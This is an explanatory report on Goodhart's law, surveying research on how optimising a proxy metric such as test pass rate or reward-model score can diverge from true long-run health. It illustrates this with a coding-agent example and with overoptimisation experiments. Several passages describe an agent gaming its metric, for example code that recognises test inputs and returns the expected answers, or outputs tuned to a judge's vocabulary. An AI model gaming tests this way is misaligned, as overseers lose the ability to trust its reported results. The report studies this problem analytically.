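# Why optimising a task metric can separate it from long-run system health, and how to measure the divergence

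## What are a task metric, long-run health and a health indicator?

People who build or run a system usually guide their decisions with a number that stands in for something more important and harder to measure. A company that trains an AI system to write software can count the automated tests the code passes to judge whether engineers will still be able to work on it in five years. A hospital can count the days its patients spend in bed to judge how well they recover, and a central bank can track the amount of money in circulation to judge whether prices will stay stable. This works as long as the number and the goal move together. Pushing hard on the number can weaken or even reverse that relation while the number itself continues to improve.

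Economists and social scientists have discussed the problem since the 1970s, mostly as Goodhart's law. It matters a great deal in machine learning, where training largely consists of adjusting a model to improve a number. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, single out AI because the flaws in a proxy metric matter more when more optimisation power goes into raising it.

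This report uses one example throughout. A company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, to add features to a program it sells. The agent's developers train and select it on the share of tests its code passes, which is the task metric, M. But the company's owner cares about how easily people will be able to change the program next year, which is the program's long-run health, H. The owner can't measure H yet, so they use complexity scores as a health indicator, I. These scores count such things as the number of separate paths a computer can take through a piece of code.

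Manheim and Garrabrant formally define two of these three terms. A system has a set of possible states s, which here are the versions of the program that the agent might produce. The goal assigns a real number to each state, and so does the metric M(s). The person in charge, whom they call "the regulator", does not know the goal's values and has to act on M(s). In the simplest case, the regulator accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, much as a team might accept only code that passes at least 95% of its tests. Manheim and Garrabrant call any assignment of numbers to states a measure, which becomes a metric once somebody uses it to make decisions.

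Their scheme has no I and doesn't need one in theory, where the goal can be stipulated. But anyone who claims that M and H have diverged in a real codebase must have used some indicator I to judge H, and that indicator will have faults. A complexity score, for example, can rise because the program does more, and it can stay low in a program that nobody can maintain because nobody wrote down what the parts are for. So a finding that the number of tests passed and the complexity score both rose is about M and I, and drawing a conclusion about H takes a further argument.

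The letters stand for roles, and a quantity's role can change. If the company starts to penalise complexity during training, complexity becomes part of M, and the company needs to check again whether it still indicates H.

H is the hardest of the three to define. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists an unclear or incoherent goal among the main causes of failure, and points out that when committee members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all their goals. "Easy to change" has a milder form of this problem, since a program may be easy to extend with new payment methods but hard to move to a new database. The owner can settle this by choosing a definition, such as the hours a competent engineer would need next year to make a fixed list of changes, with fewer hours meaning better health. H is then measurable in principle, but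 only late and at some expense. Other kinds of health are harder to measure because the harm never appears in a form anyone can count.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary aggregates, which are different measures of the money in an economy, to help control inflation. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog and evidently written by Goodhart himself, acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse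 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The main evidence for the remark is the comparison between targeted and untargeted aggregates, since both went through the same oil shock. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that Andersen later found the same pattern, with the targeted aggregate in each country relating to the economy differently from the others. The comparison is imperfect because governments had picked the aggregate with the best record, and a record picked for being the best tends to look worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. In the reposted account, Goodhart himself calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

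Donald Campbell, a social scientist who worked on the evaluation of public programmes, published a harsher version in 1976, and Manheim thinks Campbell had the idea first. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, is that the more a society uses an indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors who earned their pay by raising pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test.

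Hoskin (1996) later wrote, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year after that, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this into the version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

These statements have different meanings, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a statistical relation. The second half of Campbell's is about damage to the thing measured, which is much worse. Strathern's is about a measure ceasing to be good, without specifying how.

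### Viability

Viability is a narrower notion of health that avoids some of the trouble with defining H. A system is viable as long as it stays within the limits beyond which it fails. An animal, for example, has to keep its temperature and energy reserves within bounds, and a firm has to be able to pay its debts.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, show how to measure this. Their simulated forager moves across a plane, burns fuel at a constant rate and refuels when it reaches a resource. It dies when its fuel runs out. Viability is the expected lifetime, V = E[T], where T is the time at which a forager dies and E denotes the average over many runs. They report V in units of how long a full tank lasts, so V = 1 for a forager that starts full and never finds a resource. This definition is attractive because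 the interplay of forager and environment determines V, so nobody has to decide how much the forager's accomplishments are worth.

They then added noise to the forager's sensor, so that it headed off course after spotting a resource, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The expected lifetime hardly changed up to a critical noise level, then fell steeply. If other systems have similar thresholds, an indicator such as sensor accuracy can worsen for a long time without reducing viability, until a little more worsening reduces it sharply.

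For the program in the running example, the dead state might begin when rewriting it from scratch becomes cheaper than changing it, and V would be the expected time until then. This is well defined, but it leaves out a lot, because viability is only a minimum requirement for H. Two programs may both last ten years even though every change to one costs twice as much as it would in the other, and the owner would not call them equally healthy.

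### Correlation, and the behaviour it was measured on

The usual evidence that a metric is good is a correlation. The Pearson correlation r is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes r on the ranks. If four pieces of code score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on M and 1, 2, 3 and 100 on H, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.79. Rank correlation is more relevant when the metric is used only to pick a winner.

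Both ignore levels. Take 30 points of health away from every piece of code and neither correlation moves at all.

Positive correlations also don't chain together, so M can correlate positively with I, and I with H, without M correlating positively with H. Manheim gives the example that taller people and better-coordinated people are both better at basketball, yet very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. Suppose that tests passed correlate at 0.6 with a favourable complexity score, and that this score correlates at 0.6 with ease of change. The correlation between tests passed and ease of change can then lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. When two correlations are positive, the third is certain to be positive only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71, and indicators that good are uncommon.

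A correlation also depends on the population in which it is measured. Height predicts basketball skill among adults in general, but Manheim notes that among the very tallest, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. The most important population here is the reference distribution, the range of behaviour in which M was first found to move with H. This is usually the system's behaviour before anyone optimised it. The company may have compared test results with maintenance costs on code by its own engineers, who were not trying to pass tests by any means possible, so the comparison covers only that sort of code. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a similar situation, in which a prediction model is trained on clean data and then applied to people who alter their own data, at some cost, because they know the model will be used to assess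 them.

### Applying pressure and measuring it

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection. The agent writes n candidate solutions to the same job, and the developers score each one on M and keep the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, this is the reference behaviour. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure without any retraining.

Often there is no test suite to supply M. For instance, people can judge how helpful an answer is, but a program cannot simply count it. Developers then train a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and fit a neural network that gives every output a score. A larger difference between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output. The score, which becomes the task metric, estimates what people would approve of on a quick look. It can fail to track H because the estimate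 is wrong or because people approve of the wrong outputs.

To see how far optimisation has carried a system from where it began, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible output x, take the probability that the optimised system produces it, divide by the probability that the reference system does, and take the logarithm. The average of this over the optimised system's outputs is the KL divergence:

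KL(new ‖ ref) = Σ p_new(x) · log [ p_new(x) / p_ref(x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two systems behave identically, and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference agent solves a job in each of two styles half the time, and the optimised agent uses the first style 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two agents gives 0.51, so the KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people use it as one.

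For best-of-n, if no two candidates tie, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and only 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the metric, so picking the best of sixteen moves the system equally far whether the metric is excellent or worthless. KL divergence therefore measures optimisation pressure and, despite its name, does not measure the divergence between a metric and health.

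### Three things that "divergence" can mean

That second kind of divergence covers three separate changes. The correlation between M and H can weaken, M can overstate H by more than it used to, or H can fall while M rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the first of these, the collapse of the statistical relation under optimisation. In one of their examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests then correlate less than before, but this does not imply that the outcome is worse overall. In their simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for high M widens the gap between metric and goal, but the goal is still higher than it would have been without selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) likewise divides the law into forms of different severity.

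A made-up example illustrates the differences. Developers train one agent in three different ways, which gives four checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the original. Each checkpoint does the same four jobs. M and H both run from 0 to 100, and the developers have matched the scales so that the original checkpoint has the same average on both.

| Checkpoint | M on the four jobs | H on the four jobs | Mean M | Mean H | Gap (M − H) | Correlation |
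|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 40, 60, 50, 70 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60, 80, 50, 70 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 45, 65, 55, 75 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0.8 |
| C | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 30, 50, 40, 60 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 0.8 |

At checkpoint A the correlation has vanished, so the owner can no longer use test results to tell which jobs went well. The code is still healthier on average than at the start, by exactly as much as the test results indicate. At checkpoint B the correlation is as strong as at the start and the code is a little healthier, but the test results now overstate its health by 15 points. At checkpoint C health has fallen by 10 points while the metric has risen by 20, and the correlation is still 0.8.

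The changes are only partly independent. If M rises and H falls, M − H must grow, so the third change always brings the second. The second can occur without the third, as B shows, and either can occur without the first.

B and C have the same test results on every job, so the owner cannot tell from M alone which of the two agents the company has. Adding the correlation would not help, because it is also the same for both. The owner has to measure the level of H, even if only roughly and on a few jobs.

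Real metrics and real health seldom share a scale, and a reward model's scores have no meaningful zero. The usual solution is to fit the relation between M and H on the reference distribution, then measure how far actual health falls below the prediction. In the table, the straight line that best fits the starting agent predicts a mean H of 71 for an agent with a mean M of 75. B falls 11 points below that prediction and C falls 26 points below it.

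The correlation also depends on which jobs are included. It is 0.8 within the starting agent's jobs and 0.8 within C's jobs, but only 0.27 across all eight, because the agent with the better test results has the less healthy code. Anyone who reports a correlation between a metric and health must therefore state whether it holds across the outputs of one system or across systems under different amounts of pressure.

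## Why does a metric that tracked health stop tracking it once it is optimised?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric M can stop tracking health H. In the regressional variant, M contains error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relation between M and H no longer holds. In the causal variant, somebody acts on the system in a way that raises M without improving H. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits people's use of M.

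The variants often occur together. Knowing which one is present isn't enough to predict whether health will fall, because each can raise H, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on further conditions.

### Selecting for error

Suppose the coding agent writes 100 versions of the same feature. Each version's health H follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Its test score is M = H + E, where the error E is also standard normal and is independent of H. The developers keep the version with the highest M.

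The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. M is the sum of two such quantities, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winning version scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Health and error contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of any high score comes from health and half from luck with the tests. The winning version's health is therefore about 1.77 on average.

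An owner who expected health of 3.55 will be disappointed, but the code is still much healthier than average. Picking the best of 1,000 would raise the score to 4.58 and health to 2.29, so the gap between them grows while health still rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that it is also the easiest to correct, because someone who knows how noisy the tests are can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Here that means halving every score, which gives a realistic estimate of health but doesn't change which version wins.

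The correlation between M and H also weakens, from 0.71 across all versions to 0.30 within the top 1% by test score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normally distributed errors, the correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the result to errors that are related to health. Let a be the variance of H, b the variance of E and c their covariance. If H and E are jointly normal, the average health of everything that scores above a high threshold m is approximately

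(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

The numerator is the covariance of H and M. So if H and M are jointly normal and the metric correlated positively with health at the start, selecting harder on the metric will continue to yield healthier outputs. This is called the benign case because the correlation vanishes while health rises. If health falls, either H and M are not jointly normal or something besides selection is affecting health.

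### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are rare in such a distribution, but far more common than in a bell curve.

We can see what difference this makes by keeping H standard normal and replacing the error with one, E, that is always at least 1 and has density 3/E⁴. Its standard deviation is 0.87, slightly smaller than before, so the metric has improved by the usual measure of noise. The table gives the average health of versions at each score.

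| Score M | Average H, normal error | Average H, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With the heavy-tailed error, average health peaks at a score of around 4 and then falls back towards zero, its value without any selection. A health of 10 is so improbable that a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error, in which case the score carries very little information about health.

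*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. Suppose that the error is independent of health H and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that H has a sufficiently lighter one. Then as the threshold for M rises without limit, average health returns to its level without selection. The owner loses everything that moderate selection had gained, but ends up no worse off than at the start.

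El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when H is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They also explain why M and H can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. To pass a threshold m, a version with health g needs an error of at least m − g. When errors follow a power law, the average amount by which an error exceeds a minimum is proportional to that minimum. A less healthy version therefore needs a larger error to pass, and when it does pass, it tends to exceed the threshold by more. In their model, the correlation among top scorers can fall to about −0.5.

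From this they derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If M and H correlate at ρ, trouble starts when less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates is kept. For a correlation of 0.9, that is about half of them. Keeping only the top 1% without trouble would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that health is bounded and errors follow a power law. When health also follows a power law, selection can be much stricter before trouble starts. In one of their plots, it starts only when about one candidate in four million is kept.

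Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. Developers who train a model on a reward score usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that a model that behaves much as it did before will avoid the score's worst errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

A model's average score can rise substantially with little KL divergence from the starting model, even if health does not improve. If the starting model scores above x with probability 1/x³, it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. Training it to do so once in a hundred, while changing nothing else, raises its average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Picking the better of two candidates already produces 0.19. If the model is instead trained to score above 100,000 once in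 ten thousand outputs, the average still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0024.

With light tails, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average score. If the errors are also independent of health, and health has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty enough can raise health to any level.

It therefore matters whether the scores of real reward models have heavy or light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores generally looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would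 have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. A metric with a ceiling, such as the share of tests passed, can't have a heavy upper tail.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of health should never cause overoptimisation, yet researchers have measured health falling as a reward score rose. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of health.

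### Errors that depend on health

Average health can stop rising with the score threshold if the error depends on health, even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of health. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which health, H, is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for versions with H between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Almost every extreme score then belongs to a version with middling health, because only those scores contain error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average health as 0, but it should be 1, because the healthiest of these versions need the least error to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since average health would rise without limit if the errors were independent of health.

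Optimising a metric can also push health below where it started. If clean code gets reliable test scores while tangled code gets erratic ones, usually a little too low but occasionally far too high, the very highest scores go to tangled code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of health, but has thicker tails where health is worse. In that case, average health falls without limit as selection tightens. Checking the tests for bias and noise at every level of code quality would not reveal the problem.

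Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which health can't be negative and low health goes with large errors. Selecting on M drives average health to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a lighter tail ties large errors more tightly to low health. This reverses the usual advice about tails. The example is a special construction, so it is mainly a warning against relying too much on tails alone.

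### Leaving the range that anyone checked

The extremal variant can occur even when M contains no random error. Suppose M rises by one point for every error check the agent adds to a feature. Each check makes the program a little safer but also gives engineers more code to understand and update. Let x be the number of checks, with M = x and H = x − x²/100.

The company's engineers add between 0 and 10 checks per feature. If all whole numbers in that range are equally common, M and H correlate at 0.9995, and the metric would pass almost any validation study. An agent under pressure to raise M keeps adding checks. Health peaks at 50 checks, returns to zero at 100, and falls to −75 at 150.

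Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. A simple relation fits the unoptimised cases because the term it omits is too small to notice there, but optimisation then moves the system to where that term dominates. They distinguish this from a change in regime, where the relation is different beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built to withstand. No amount of data from below the boundary reveals anything about the relation beyond it.

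Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Regressional error shows up in existing data as scatter around the line. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change as optimisation increases.

### Features that the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a metric that perfectly measures what it covers but leaves out some of what matters. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a metric that depends on fewer than L of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so past some point one can rise only if another falls.

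Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total health is the sum of the four. To represent users' finite attention, the model limits the sum of the attributes' squares to at most 100. The metric includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. The metric is 2 and total health is 16. Early optimisation helps, because revenue and engagement are so low that moving a little attention to them does a lot of good. When all four attributes reach 5, the metric is 10 and total health is 20, its maximum. The metric can still rise, so optimisation continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The metric has then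 reached its maximum of 14.1, but total health has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges at all, it drives every attribute omitted from the metric to its minimum. The proof is essentially that the machine can't settle while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, because it could score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into an attribute the metric includes.

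That alone doesn't make the outcome bad, but their second theorem gives two conditions under which it must be. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which will usually be true if each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. If both hold, optimising any metric that omits something eventually pushes total health below any given level, whatever algorithm is used. The theorem assumes that optimisation runs to completion and that nobody changes the metric along the way.

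For the coding agent, the shared resource might be the computing time the company allows for each job. The more time the agent spends passing one more test, the less it has for removing duplicated code or explaining what a function is for. Better tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the existing tests were already accurate in what they measured.

### Acting on the system

Developers can run into any of the problems above just by choosing among finished outputs. Training also changes how the agent produces those outputs, so it matters why M and H were originally correlated.

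Suppose careful planning by human engineers makes code both pass its tests and stay easy to change. If developers train the agent to plan, they act on this shared cause, and both the metric M and health H improve. But the agent might instead learn to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which raises M but not H. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. The correlation among engineers can't show which of these will happen, because the engineers differed in how well they planned and none of them cheated.

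*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a milder version. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give credit for length, and selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The causal variant can occur even when everyone understands the original relation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

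In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi reports a case from a production system that involved no model retraining. An automatic procedure revised the written instructions for a system that identifies defects, and a second model judged the reasons the system gave. One revision led the system to use vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is one author's account of one incident, but it reports the metric and the outcome separately.

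Health does not change in examples like these. It falls if the manipulation uses up resources that health needed, or if the action itself does damage. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more and decides to grade students on how many questions they ask. Students then ask questions for the sake of asking, including some that disrupt everyone's learning.

The students in that example have goals of their own, so it also involves the adversarial variant. The best-known illustration of this variant is a story, perhaps untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

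A subtler form requires no reward. Suppose a vendor wants the company's program to depend on a library that the vendor sells. The vendor finds out which shortcuts raise test scores without making the code healthier, and supplies versions of the program that combine those shortcuts with the library. The owner picks the versions with the highest scores and so picks the library without intending to. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version, the owner's metric is health plus another quantity X, and the other agent, here the vendor, makes X high exactly where its own goal is met. Even weak selection by that agent is then enough to make the owner's selection serve the agent's goal.

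Selection on error looked harmless in the earlier model because the errors were fixed in advance and had nothing to do with anyone's plans. An adversary breaks that assumption by looking for errors and putting them where they will decide the outcome. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this, because they considered the AI models of 2022 too weak to carry out such strategies. They cautioned that their findings might not extend to stronger models.

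### Damage that arrives late

A metric of current output can also mislead when the way that output is produced determines what will be possible later. Manheim notes that outcomes often fall outside the period anyone can measure. A small model can show the problem without noise or cheating.

Let K be the health of the program, starting at 100. Each period the company puts a share s of its effort into new features and the rest into upkeep. The metric is the number of features it delivers, s × K. Health is then multiplied by 1.1 − 0.2s, so it grows by 10% if all the effort goes into upkeep and shrinks by 10% if none does.

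With s = 0.5 the factor is 1, so health stays at 100 and the company delivers 50 features every period. With s = 1 it delivers 100 features in the first period, but health starts to decline.

| Period | Health and output with s = 1 | Total output so far, s = 1 | Total output so far, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 66 | 410 | 250 |
| 8 | 48 | 570 | 400 |
| 16 | 21 | 815 | 800 |
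| 17 | 19 | 833 | 850 |

Output with s = 1 doesn't drop below 50 until period 8, when health has already more than halved. Total output doesn't fall behind the other policy's until period 17. A manager who compared total output under the two policies after a year of monthly periods would therefore choose s = 1, even though the program's health had fallen to less than a third of its original level.

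Stopping in period 8 doesn't undo the damage. If the company then switches to s = 0.5, health stays at 48 and output settles at 24 per period, about half of what the patient policy delivers. To restore health to 100, the company would have to deliver nothing for eight periods.

In the s = 1 run, output equals health in every period, so the two correlate perfectly and output is an excellent measure of current health. But the manager can't use output to choose between values of s. In the first period, health is 100 under both policies, while output is 100 under s = 1 and 50 under the other. To choose, the manager needs to know how changing s affects later health, which a correlation under a single policy doesn't measure.

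The model is deterministic, and its rates are invented. Real programs may decay more slowly or recover more easily. But if a policy raises output by drawing down the stock that output depends on, the gain comes before the loss, whatever the exact rates are.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related problem, in which a recommender changes its user's tastes. Each piece of content is a number, and the user likes content near a preferred value, which gradually shifts towards what they have already seen. The metric underestimates this shift, giving the user's original taste the weight of 50 past items when the true weight is 5. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms, which differed only in how far they adjusted their recommendations in response to feedback. The metric and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest metric achieved a true satisfaction of only 986,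 compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that when a metric underestimates a feedback loop, choosing the algorithm that scores highest on it can yield a very poor one, even if the metric correlates well with true satisfaction overall.

### When optimisation does no harm

A metric's error affects which output is chosen only if it differs between the options. If every version's test score overstates health by 30 points, the scores still rank the versions correctly. Wahi makes this point about best-of-n selection, where drawing more candidates can't cause a systematic fall in health if the metric is health plus a constant.

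The same holds for any metric that rises whenever health rises, as long as the developers are choosing single outputs. It may not hold when they compare averages. Suppose health H is never negative and the metric is M = H², so M ranks every output correctly. One agent always produces code with a health of 5, so its average M is 25. Another produces code with a health of 0 half the time and 8 the other half, so its average health is 4 but its average M is 32. Developers who compare the two agents on average M will choose the one whose code is less healthy on average. This can't happen if M differs from H only by a constant.

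Selection is also safe when differences in health are large enough to outweigh the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if health has a heavier power-law tail than the error does, the correlation between M and H among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection tightens. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extremely good output. This might describe a search for a rare breakthrough, where a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, but it fits routine code less well.

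An incomplete metric can still be safe to optimise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the metric scores the remaining attributes the way the person values them, any gain in the metric is an equal gain in total health. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine leave many unlisted attributes unchanged.

The other solution is to keep updating the metric. Optimising a metric built from the attributes that currently matter most to the person is guaranteed to improve total health only near the starting point, and only if the machine lowers omitted attributes solely to free resources for the included ones. The person therefore has to update the metric before the machine moves too far from that point. In the recommender example, that would mean adding diversity and well-being to the metric before all four attributes reached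 5. This requires someone to watch the omitted attributes, and the machine mustn't change the world faster than people can respond.

Only the last of these conditions limits how far the system may move from its starting point. Wahi argues that distance alone can't determine whether the metric still tracks health, because a system can move far in directions where the metric remains accurate, while a small move can be enough to concentrate on a nearby exploit. An agent that learns to document everything it writes may behave very differently from the original and leave the program healthier. The model that scored above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs had hardly moved from its starting point.

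## What do experiments show when the true objective is known?

Measuring the health H of a real program takes years, so experimenters replace H with a quantity a computer can calculate. They hide this quantity from the optimiser, have the optimiser improve a metric M, and record both values as optimisation increases.

### A large reward model in the role of the truth

Later experiments follow the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They then labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language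 model against each one. The smaller model's score is M, and the gold reward stands in for H. Using people instead of the gold model would have cost too much, because the effects are small and the curves need many measurements.

They applied pressure by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. Two simple curves fitted the gold reward R:

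Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ for each method and each small reward model. A larger α makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

Setting the slope of gold reward to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that d.

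If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates per question. Erasing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million candidates, so few developers would do it by accident. Erasing the gain is much easier with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would therefore erase the whole gain.

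Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve still predicted the gold reward well over the larger range. The curve for reinforcement learning has weaker support, because they chose its form after trying several on data they already had. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

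Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the language model being optimised had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, and the gap between M and gold reward was almost the same. This is surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger model did gain less from optimisation, because it started out better. Only two sizes were tested, both small by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

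Penalising KL divergence did not help either. At any given divergence, runs with the penalty had a higher M but no higher gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in gold reward, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

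Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning suggests that retraining the reward model between stages would help. If developers cover the same distance d in k equal stages, train a new reward model on fresh labels for each stage, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward should be higher by βd log k. They did not test this prediction.

### The same shape without a reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers that people have compared and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the other, than it was under the starting model. There is no separate score to exploit, so one might hope to avoid overoptimisation.

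Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that too much optimisation with these algorithms can make a model's outputs worse. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and allowing seven different amounts of movement from the starting model. They measured true quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the summary in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence, the measure of movement from the starting model, increased. When they allowed a lot of movement, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

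The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The common finding is therefore that performance rises and then falls, not that it follows a particular formula.

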